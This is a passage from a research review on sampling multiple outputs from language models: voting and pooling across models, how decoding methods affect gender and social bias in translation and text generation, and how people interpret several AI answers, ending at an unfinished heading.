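The median had the lowest error for all ten models, though the gain for GPT-4 was negligible. It was also the best or equal-best choice for predicting economic figures and the 2024 US election, but the benefit was less consistent for a German election. Even the best estimates for the containers were off by about half on average, so the median mostly removes wild guesses. It is a poor rule for exact facts because it can select an unlikely answer. In the company example, the median is 1994, the least likely year in the model's distribution.

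### Pooling different models

Nearly all the candidates so far have come from one model. Adding other models should help if they make different errors, but two findings on whether they do seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when more than one model got a MATH problem wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

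These percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted only those that several models got wrong. Suppose one model makes a consistent error on each of 100 questions. A second model gets 80 of them right, gives the same wrong answer to 10 and gives a different wrong answer to the other 10. The overlap is 10% by the first measure (10 of 100) and 50% by the second (10 of 20), so both findings could be true of the same pair of models.

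Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if the second model made it consistently, which lowers their figure. The 53% is based on few problems, because the test had only 128 and each model's leading answer was wrong on between 5 and 33 of them. A figure like the 9.6% is more useful for deciding whether to consult a second model, since it measures what share of the first model's consistent errors the second would repeat. However, the second model in that comparison was five times as large, so using it alone might have worked as well.

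Some agreement between models has nothing to do with knowledge. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models a random string of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models made choices that correlated at up to 0.35. Models that share such a tendency can agree even when both are guessing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. One of the tasks was to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula for the effective number of samples gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The formula is relevant to voting here because the correlation is between the voters.

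The panel scored 72.0% on that dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. But people disagree about many of the items, so some of these errors were defensible minority opinions.

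In Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, pooling did much better. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A panel consisting of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 then solved the problem once each, without seeing the solutions, and the system selected the answer most common among the panel. The results, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Vote among Qwen3's solutions | Panel's choice | Coverage | All four panel members give the same wrong answer |
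|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad maths | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500, competition maths | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

The panel chose a correct answer on AIME 2024 whenever Qwen3 had produced one, though the 20-point gain comes from only six of 30 problems. On each of the four benchmarks Liu used for comparison, the panel also matched or beat four models trained to score solutions. The GPQA scores are surprisingly close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test's settings or grading may have affected them.

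The last column matters most to a user who relies on agreement, because no vote can detect those errors. Liu gives the rate as

sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where M is the number of models, p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E averages over the problems, and s is the chance that a model that errs gives the most attractive wrong answer. If all four models fail on 20% of problems and s is 0.5, they give that same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or 1.25%, of all problems. If s is 0.9, the figure is 13%. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro.

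Correlation alone can't explain why Liu's panel helped and Kohli's did not. Errors in Liu's panel had an average correlation of 0.47, slightly higher than in Kohli's. But correlation measures whether models fail on the same items, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Kohli's models had only two or three labels to choose from, so they often chose the same wrong one. In a maths problem with thousands of possible answers, wrong answers are more likely to differ, so two matching right answers can outvote two different wrong ones.

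Liu compared the panel mainly with repeated samples from one model, while Kohli compared it with the panel's best member. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the best member when the models differ greatly in strength. A panel is therefore most useful when nobody knows which model is best for the question.

### Comparing the reasoning

A correct minority can win if a system examines the reasons for each answer instead of counting answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide each solution into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another model sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses the better-reasoned branch. They also train this model on examples in which the number of solutions following each branch doesn't reveal which branch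 is right.

With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points. On problems where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, which voting always gets wrong, it found the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on AMC, a maths competition.

Ghosh and colleagues used a similar approach for maths, asking a model to check its own solutions at the points where they diverge. With five samples from Llama 3.3 on MATH, this reached 65% accuracy, compared with 59% for a majority vote. At least one of the five samples was correct on 70% of the problems, so even perfect selection could have added only five more points. QwQ-32B, a smaller model trained for long reasoning, scored 91%.

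## Whether multiple candidates reduce social bias

Text can be biased without containing a false statement, so results on accuracy don't settle whether multiple candidates help with social bias. The term also covers three different problems:

- One group appears as the default. For example, every doctor in a model's stories is a man.
- The text is negative about a group, for example by linking it with crime.
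- A model treats two groups differently. It may write something negative about 30% of the people in one group and 10% of those in another.

Generating several outputs can reduce one bias-related problem and worsen another. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs about one group are negative, and a lower share are negative about a second group. If the second group's rate also rises to 30%, the gap disappears, but the model produces more negative text than before.

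### The best case

Suppose a model translates a sentence about a doctor whose gender the source doesn't specify, and it assigns "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3. With greedy decoding, every user gets "he". With sampling, 70% of users get "he" at temperature 1 and 84% at temperature 0.5. Users can't tell from a single translation that the source leaves the gender unspecified, but seeing both versions makes this clear and lets them choose the right one.

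If a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7, ten samples will include both pronouns about 97% of the time. But if the probability is 0.98, all ten will use "he" 82% of the time, and post-training often produces distributions this narrow. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities in the 70/30 test described earlier, GPT-4o switched its answer from A to B but still never produced the mixture. A model could therefore estimate the share of doctors who are women accurately and still write "he" in every sample.

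### Beam search and pronouns

In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared beam search with sampling on German-to-English translation. Beam search normally gives much better translations, so they stopped training the beam search model after a third of one pass through the data to match the two systems' BLEU scores. Both then scored 16.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

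When the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones. German usually marks the gender in such sentences, so these male defaults were also translation errors.

The undertrained model weakens this comparison, because a model that has seen less data may overuse common words whatever the decoding rule. But Roberts and colleagues found a similar pattern in fully trained models. Lowering the temperature or using beam search shifted translations into English towards male pronouns. Translations into German shifted towards "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore more common than "er" ("he"). So the search favours the more frequent pronoun, which is often but not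 always the male one. Sampling avoids this, but it lowered the fully trained model's score by 14 BLEU points.

### Showing two translations on purpose

Google Translate is the best-known product to show users both feminine and masculine translations. Until 2018 it gave only one translation per query, and Kuczmarski (2018) acknowledged in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that it inadvertently replicated existing gender biases. For example, Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, "o", but the service used "he" when translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" and "she" when translating the Turkish for "he/she is a nurse".

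Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes the first version of the fix:

1. A classifier decides whether the Turkish query leaves gender open. Google estimated that about 10% of queries do.
2. The translation model receives the query three times, once with a tag requesting a feminine translation, once with a masculine tag and once with no tag.
3. A filter checks that the feminine and masculine versions differ only in gender. If one says "really" and the other "actually", the user sees only the default translation.

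The system found only about 60% of the queries that should have had two translations. When Google extended the approach to more languages, generating the two versions independently missed up to 40% of eligible queries, because the versions often differed in more than gender. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the replacement, which writes one translation and then uses a second model to change its gender. Google found that, for Turkish, the replacement reduced gender choices that the source didn't specify by 95%, compared with 60% for the earlier system. When the service showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

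This is good evidence that alternatives can remove a default, but it doesn't support sampling many outputs and showing them all. Google abandoned independent generation because the extra variation interfered. The pair also doesn't show whether the model favored one gender 70/30 or 98/2, though a user who knows the doctor's gender doesn't need that figure.

A sentence about several people of unstated gender needs more than two translations. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four valid Spanish translations. With n such people there are 2ⁿ translations, so ten people would require 1,024. The paper's model instead writes one translation with a choice at each gendered phrase: "el secretario" or "la secretaria", "enojado" or "enojada" (angry), and "el jefe" or "la jefa".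 This resembles the lattice described earlier, except that the model links each choice to a person, so "secretaria" always goes with "enojada". Without these links, the three choices would give eight sentences, half of them ungrammatical.

Garg and colleagues also set conditions for showing alternative translations. "She is a boss" specifies gender, so it should have only a feminine translation. When there are alternatives, they should differ only in gender, because a difference in formality or general wording could itself encode bias.

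### Picking the right gender from a beam

Where the source sentence does state the gender, a system can look for a candidate translation that matches it. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) tested this on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of someone named only by profession. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure," and its translation is correct if it refers to the doctor as a woman.

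They produced candidates in two ways. One was ordinary beam search. The other took the best translation, listed every way of changing the gender of its words, and searched only among those variants. They then either returned the most probable candidate or reranked the list, preferring candidates whose gender matched the English pronoun. A separate language model worked out whom the pronoun referred to. The percentages of people translated with the right gender were:

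| Candidates | Selection | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 4 | Most probable | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Beam of 20 | Most probable | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Beam of 20 | Matches the pronoun | 72.9 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Beam of 20, gender variants | Most probable | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| Beam of 20, gender variants | Matches the pronoun | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

A selection rule that used information about gender reduced gender bias in the translations and hardly affected their general quality. A larger beam and added gender variants didn't help by themselves. The list contained better translations, but the model ranked them below the wrong ones.

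A general-purpose quality scorer doesn't have such a rule and may add its own bias. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) gave 11 scorers pairs of human translations that differed only in gender, where the source text didn't specify gender. Most scorers rated the masculine version higher. With one scorer and a typical quality threshold, 75% of masculine translations into Italian passed, compared with 63% of equally valid feminine ones.

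They then sampled 50 translations per sentence and used a scorer to pick one. They measured the male default by subtracting matches with the masculine reference from matches with the feminine one, so zero means balance and a negative score means a masculine skew. Greedy decoding scored −45.7, compared with −46.8 when an older scorer, CometKiwi 22, was used and −43.5 with a newer one, CometKiwi 23 XXL. Both scorers improved overall quality, but neither came close to removing the male default.

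The newer scorer narrowed the gap slightly even though it too favours masculine forms. Sampling probably put more feminine translations in the pool than greedy decoding would have produced. Comparing the results with a randomly chosen sample would have separated the effect of sampling from that of the scorer. *FairQE* (2026) again found that existing scorers favoured masculine translations of gender-neutral sources in most language pairs.

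### More varied text, more negative text

These translation studies measure which group appears in the output. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) did the main early study of how varied outputs describe groups, *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Their prompts covered groups defined by gender, race, religious belief and sexual orientation. Some were short openings such as "The man worked as" and "The gay person was known for", and others were the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences.

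For each prompt and decoding setting, the models generated 100 texts, and the researchers cut each one to a single sentence. They varied temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 and the nucleus sampling cutoff p from 0.1 to 0.9. They also tested sampling from only the k most probable tokens, with k from 10 to 2,000. One program scored the sentiment of each text, and a classifier scored regard, meaning how favorably the text portrays the group. The researchers measured diversity as the entropy of three-word sequences.

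More diverse settings gave more negative text. The correlation between diversity and the share of negative texts was above 0.83 for the short openings and above 0.90 for the Wikipedia prompts, for all three decoding methods and both measures. At the same time, the average gap between related groups shrank. In the examples below, the first row comes from raising the temperature and the second from raising p:

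| Model | Negative regard, better-treated group | Negative regard, worse-treated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Women: 15.6% to 28.1% | Men: 26.6% to 32.9% | 11.0 to 4.8 points |
| GPT-Neo | Christians: 14.2% to 34.9% | Atheists: 37.6% to 45.5% | 23.4 to 10.6 points |

The gap shrank because the models wrote more negative text about the group that had previously fared better. GPT-2 goes from failing to passing the group fairness condition given earlier, with a tolerance of five percentage points, even though its text about both men and women has become more negative. An evaluation that reports only the gap would not show this change in the text.

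Word choice is part of the cause. Using a list of 4,783 negative words, Dhamala and colleagues found that raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of negative words in GPT-Neo's texts about Christians from 0.34% to 1.67%, and in those about atheists from 2.26% to 2.63%. Raising p adds rarer words to texts about every group, but the common phrases the model keeps to at low p were already fairly negative for atheists.

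They conclude that negativity was unrelated to human ratings of text quality. That seems too strong, since several of the correlations they list are clearly negative, including one of −0.88 for temperature. Poorly written text may therefore also tend to be more negative in some settings. To check that the classifiers still worked on badly written text, they compared automatic scores with human labels on 164 poor outputs and found correlations of 0.72 for regard and 0.51 for sentiment.

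Changing the setting could also reverse which group did better. GPT-2's outputs favored Christians over Muslims at low values of p, but favored Muslims when p was above about 0.65. Testing at only one setting can therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had no instruction or preference training, so the link between diversity and negative text may not apply to current assistants. The effects in newer tests are mostly smaller and less consistent, though these tests measure stereotypes rather than negative regard.

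*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for stereotypes in a Nepali context with deterministic output, with a temperature of 0.7, and with nucleus sampling added. The models' ranking by bias hardly changed across these settings, though nucleus sampling slightly reduced the most extreme scores for some models. In almost every setting, the models completed sentences in stereotyped ways more often than they agreed with stereotypes when asked, so asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype is a poor way to predict bias in the text it generates.

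Two studies examined social bias in generated programs, such as using an applicant's age in a decision that shouldn't depend on it. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the bias rate of standard models from 0.51 to 0.43, but also lowered code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. Models with built-in reasoning barely changed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which used older models such as GPT-3.5, found that no single temperature minimized bias in all of them.

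Decoding matters much more in diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Che, Haque and colleagues (*Who Gets Unmasked?*, 2026) had two such models, LLaDA and Dream, write stories about people in 60 occupations. Before a model filled in any words, they measured the probability that the main character would be a woman. This probability closely matched how often the main character was a woman in samples drawn to follow the model's distribution as faithfully as possible.

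LLaDA's default rule draws a token for every blank, keeps the most probable ones and leaves the rest blank for a later step. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, the rule is more likely to keep a drawn "he" than a drawn "she". Che and colleagues estimate that this preference multiplies the odds in favour of the more probable option by 2.3, which lowers a 40% chance of "she" to 22%.

They summarize the overall effect with a slope β in

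logit s = α + β logit b

where b is the model's own probability of a female character, s is the share of stories that have one, and the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A slope of 1 with α at 0 reproduces the model's probabilities. LLaDA's default had a slope of 1.80 and greedy decoding 2.17. With α at 0, those slopes would turn a 70% chance into 82% and 86%. Part of the increase comes from the temperature of 0.5 used in the test, but under the default rule the slope stayed above 1.4 even at a temperature of 1.3.

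A second effect made male characters more common. LLaDA first fills in the positions it is most confident about, and these early words tended to suit a male character before any pronoun appeared. When the model was evenly balanced between men and women for a prompt, 55% of characters were men if it filled one blank per step and 80% if it filled four. In an extreme case, the model gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but only 21% of its stories had one.

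Che and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which, like most assistants, writes one token at a time. Women were 78.6% of its main characters with sampling at temperature 1 and 81.7% with greedy decoding, so greedy decoding only slightly strengthened what was here a female default. These percentages combine all occupations, so larger changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) ran three diffusion models with 24 sampling settings each and found that their scores on bias benchmarks also varied with the setting.

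### B-score

A model may answer differently if it can see what it said before. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, use this to detect bias. They ask a multiple-choice question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation, shuffling the options each time. The score for an answer a is

B(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

where the two terms are the shares of the separate and consecutive answers that are a. When GPT-4o had to generate a random digit, it chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations and about 10% of the time within one, so the B-score of 7 is about 0.6. Raising the temperature to 1.5 was less effective, since GPT-4o still chose 7 about 40% of the time.

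Vo and colleagues wrote 36 questions on nine topics, including gender, race and politics. For each topic, one question asked for a random choice, one for an opinion, one for an easy fact and one for a hard fact. Bias in their sense includes any unjustified favourite, such as the number 7, as well as social bias. The table gives the average frequency of GPT-4o's favourite answer, and the average B-score of the favourite across eight models:

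| Question | Separate conversations | One conversation | B-score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Hard fact | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

For hard facts, the B-score covers only favourites that were wrong. On easy facts, GPT-4o kept giving the right answer in both settings.

Vo and colleagues also ran the method on *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark of 58,492 examples that test for stereotypes. Some of its questions ask which of two people fits a description when the text doesn't say, and the correct answer is an option such as "cannot be determined". They removed that option. Averaged over four models, the answer a model chose most often then made up 94% of its answers in separate conversations and 77% of its answers within one conversation. The models' stated confidence was 0.63 for both options, so it did not reflect the imbalance.

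A model produces a more balanced set of answers when its earlier answers are in the context. This doesn't help someone who asks only once, because the first answer has no earlier ones to draw on. The change is also hard to interpret, because the model might treat the repeated question as a request for something new and alternate between the options. That would bring the split close to even regardless of which option the model would otherwise choose.

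A more serious weakness is that the B-score can't detect a stereotype that a model repeats every time, because such a stereotype would score zero. GPT-4o scored zero on a question about a hypothetical vote because it chose Biden over Trump in every answer, in both settings. Vo and colleagues interpret this as a genuine preference rather than a bias. On BBQ, Command R had the most lopsided answers of the four models but the lowest B-score, 0.09. Its most frequent answer made up 99% of responses in separate conversations and 90% in a single conversation. Semantic entropy similarly misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

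The BBQ test also omitted the "cannot be determined" option, so it can't measure how often the models would have declined to choose. A model's favourite answer is the one it gave more often, which may not be the stereotyped one.

Vo and colleagues propose rejecting answers with a high B-score. On their own questions, adding this check to other signals, such as stated confidence, improved decisions about which answers to accept by an average of 9.3 percentage points. On three standard benchmarks, they report a gain of 2.9 points in one place and 4.8 in another. On BBQ, decisions based on the B-score alone were right 89.6% of the time. If they graded BBQ as they graded the random choices, where rejecting an overused answer counts as correct, rejecting every answer would have been right about 94% of the time.

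The method normally needs 60 answers per question, although ten of each kind gave almost the same average scores. It also needs a fixed set of options, so it can't be applied directly to a story. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old.

### Majority vote and stereotypes

There seems to be no published test of whether taking the most common of several answers reduces stereotyping compared with using a single answer. The closest is *DIF* (2025), which tests models for implicit bias with multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, it took the most common of three answers at each of several temperatures. Changing the temperature made the bias scores noisier, with no clear pattern across models. The experiment didn't vary the number of answers, so it doesn't show whether voting affects bias.

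Sampling weakens a model's default answer by sometimes returning others, but a vote over many samples should strengthen it again because the vote converges on the most probable answer. If a model chooses "he" with probability 0.7, a majority vote returns "he" 78% of the time with three samples and 98% of the time with 25.

Voting can also remove a stereotype if declining to choose is the most common answer. For ambiguous questions, *Beyond Model Weights* uses the score

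(n_bias − n_anti) / (n_bias + n_anti + n_none)

where the three counts are stereotyped answers, answers that go against the stereotype, and answers that choose neither person. Suppose a model's answers to every question split 40%, 25% and 35%. The score is 0.15 for single answers and approaches 1, the worst possible, as votes are added. If they split 30%, 20% and 50%, the score is 0.10 for single answers and approaches 0. Two models with similar scores can therefore end up at opposite extremes.

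When answers are free text, the result of a vote also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose 25% of samples say "cannot be determined", 20% say "not known", 30% give the stereotyped answer and 25% give the other one. A vote on exact wording returns the stereotyped answer. Grouping by meaning combines the first two answers, so "not known" wins with 45%. Post-trained models may decline to answer often enough for voting to help, but a developer would have to measure this for each kind of question.

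### What the shares should be

Sampling faithfully at temperature 1 removes the distortion that greedy decoding or beam search adds, but keeps the model's own bias. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.7, about 700 of a thousand samples will use "he". In Che and colleagues' test, the probability of a female character closely followed the share of women in each occupation in the United States, with rank correlations of 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream. Stories sampled this way would therefore largely reproduce the existing division of occupations between men and women.

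Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. The respondents in a simulated survey of nurses should have the same gender mix as real nurses, while a publisher of children's stories may want half the engineers in them to be women. When the text gives the gender or the question has a factual answer, equal shares are wrong. One of Vo and colleagues' easy questions asks whether Marie Curie was a male or a female scientist, and a model that split its answers evenly would be wrong half the time.

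Equal totals can also hide stereotypes. With one decoding rule, the overall share of women in Dream's stories was within 4.3 percentage points of 50%, but the slope was 2.54, so women were concentrated in the occupations the model associated with women. Equal shares are an even worse target for negative text, as the narrowing gap between men and women in GPT-2's output shows.

A developer who wants a particular split may not get it by asking for it in the prompt. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a coin, it said heads 85% of the time. Che and colleagues' method chooses the character's gender at random, using either the model's own probabilities or equal ones, and inserts the matching pronoun before the model writes the rest of the story. With equal probabilities, the share of women came within 1.4 percentage points of half in both models, and the stories became more fluent. Specifying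 the gender in the prompt also gave the right split, but more stories then remarked on the character's gender as unusual (about 3%, compared with under 0.5%).

A split between men and women also leaves out anyone who is neither. Che and colleagues tested prompts that stated which pronouns a person uses. When the person used "xe", LLaDA's probabilities implied the wrong pronoun 96% of the time, and its samples were wrong 95% of the time. More samples would mostly repeat that error, and a more even mix of pronouns would still be wrong because the prompt had given the right one. Inserting "xe" at the first mention reduced the rate of wrong pronouns to 58%.

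## What people do when shown several outputs

The claim's third assumption is that a person or program can use the variation among candidate outputs. The results on detection and voting show that programs sometimes can. A person who sees several answers may read only the first, choose the one that sounds best, or treat agreement among them as proof that they are correct.

### Reading one, two or three passages

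In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and UK to guess which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three questions about them. The researchers took two GPT-3.5 answers, a correct one naming the United Kingdom and a wrong one naming Germany, and edited each to at most 180 words. They used paraphrases of these as further passages. Participants were in 14 groups of 18, one for each possible sequence of right and wrong passages.

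People whose passages conflicted rated the AI's ability lower than people whose passages agreed. The two groups had similar comprehension scores, but Lee and colleagues report that inconsistency improved comprehension, based on a regression that adjusts for other factors and estimates a gain of 0.13 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.11 with two passages, and there was no significant effect with three.

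That regression is weak evidence. It adjusts for the share of passages that were right, which completely determines whether the passages conflict. When half are right, for example, they always conflict, so nobody with that share saw consistent passages and could serve as a comparison. The simple comparison is more reliable, since both groups saw right and wrong passages equally often on average, and it shows no gain. More careful reading should also have helped with the third question, about a detail that was the same in every passage, but inconsistency had no significant effect there.

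Participants also did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong. Some who noticed the conflict chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed.

The clearest results concern people whose first guess differed from the answer in most of their passages. Adding up the groups gives the number who switched to that answer:

| Passages | Majority right | Majority wrong |
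|---|---|---|
| All agree (one, two or three) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. It made them more cautious without helping them tell which answer was true. The numbers are small, and they all come from one question.

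Lee and colleagues recommend showing one output when a model is right more than about 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. They reached this by resampling the same 252 responses to simulate models of different accuracy, so the recommendation needs testing on other questions.

### Ten answers at once

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university three displays: one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. They found no statistically significant differences between the displays in workload, trust or how human the model seemed, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

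The interviews suggest that people interpret the same display differently. One participant took the overlap between ten answers as a sign that the model was reliable. Another said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also thought varied answers showed how much the model knew.

One of the questions shows how counting answers can mislead. In a logic puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers. Both have brothers, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers on one screen began by naming Keira, and some of these contradicted themselves a sentence later. A reader who counted the opening sentences would choose the wrong person, but could find the mistake by comparing the reasoning.

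### When advisers agree or split

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran a larger experiment with 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. After a first guess, they saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, then gave a final answer. The advisers were small statistical models called decision trees, each right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

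People's first guesses were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table covers cases with three advisers in which the participant's first guess differed from the majority. It gives the share of cases in which people switched to the majority's answer, calculated from Tsuchiya and Baba's averages:

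| Task | All three agree, right | All three agree, wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

As in the Nobel experiment, agreement among the advisers strongly affected whether people switched, while whether the advice was true had little effect. Following a unanimous panel still helped on average, because these advisers were more often right when they agreed. People also became more confident when the advisers agreed and less confident when they split.

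People with five advisers became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, which some participants reported. A simpler explanation is that a narrow majority is weak evidence. If five advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time, but a three-to-two majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

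Some dissent is normal even in a panel of very accurate advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often users would see it on yes-or-no questions. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but all 20 are right only 12% of the time. Exactly one dissents 27% of the time. At least two dissent the other 61% of the time, which may lead a user who expects unanimity to distrust a correct answer. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is visibly divided more often than its majority is right.

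### Correlation neglect

These calculations assume independent advisers. Correlation neglect is the tendency to treat repeated or overlapping information as independent evidence. Suppose four people estimate a quantity at 40, 20, 20 and 20, but each of the last three estimates is averaged with the first before a reader sees it. The reader sees 40, 30, 30 and 30. Averaging these gives 32.5 instead of 25, because the first estimate is included in all four numbers.

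Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people treat overlapping information as if it were independent, so their beliefs react too strongly to repeated stories. They scored each person's neglect on a scale where 0 means a full correction for the overlap and 1 means none. In the main test, the median was 0.68 with correlated information and 0.05 with independent information, with 47 people in each group. Raising the stakes barely changed the median for correlated information, which was still 0.65, but simplifying the task lowered it to 0.00.

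*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the math skills to answer correctly but approached the problem the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the correlation and the underlying independent information had large effects on their beliefs. A display that explains where its answers come from might therefore help.

Readers can become far too confident when every candidate comes from one model. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Ten identical answers are then still right only 70% of the time. A reader who mistakes them for the answers of ten independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ that the answer is right, or a probability of 99.98%.

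Real samples vary more than this, and each is a separate random draw. But all the draws come from the same probabilities, so a misconception in the model affects them all. Sasahara and colleagues point out that on a yes-or-no question, the pattern of splits is the same whether the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. In both cases, ten samples all agree about 60% of the time.

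Experiments on AI advice have found related mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes work by Agarwal and colleagues on professional radiologists, who did no better on average with AI predictions than without them. They gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who makes this second mistake treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation and so counts the shared evidence twice, which can make AI advice harmful.

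Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, directly tested how people respond to agreement among several AIs. They had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy preferences with three GPT-4o agents with scripted positions. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout, and in another, only one did. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later.

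On factual claims, participants changed their opinions fastest when all the agents opposed them, and their confidence rose quickly. When agents changed sides one by one, participants' confidence rose later but ended higher than with a single dissenter. A script fixed the agents' positions in advance, so their agreement was not evidence that a claim was true. Some participants became suspicious when agents sounded repetitive or switched sides without explanation, and kept their original view.

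This experiment involved conversation and persuasion, so its results may not apply to reading a list of samples without discussion. The Nobel experiment used repeated passages with the same answer, but it couldn't show whether repetition makes an answer more persuasive. Among people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, 14 of 15 switched after reading one passage, so a second or third could hardly have raised that rate.

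### Drafts in Google's Bard

Google's chatbot Bard had a "view other drafts" button as a standard feature beside the main reply, which opened three responses to the same prompt, according to 9to5Google's *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts* (2023). On 21 April 2023, Google made the drafts more distinct. It said in its *Release updates* (2025) that the change was meant to help users' "creative explorations", and did not mention uncertainty or error.

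In September 2023, Bard began occasionally showing two drafts side by side and asking which one the user preferred. Google used the choices to improve the chatbot, so the comparison informed the company more than the reader. That month, Google also extended a button that checks statements in a response against Google Search. For checking facts, the button has an advantage over drafts because its evidence comes from outside the model.

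Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024 and said that its collaborative features were still there. The release notes up to March 2025 don't mention the drafts button again or announce that the drafts were removed. They also don't include figures on how many people opened the drafts or whether doing so helped anyone catch an error.

### Choosing a display

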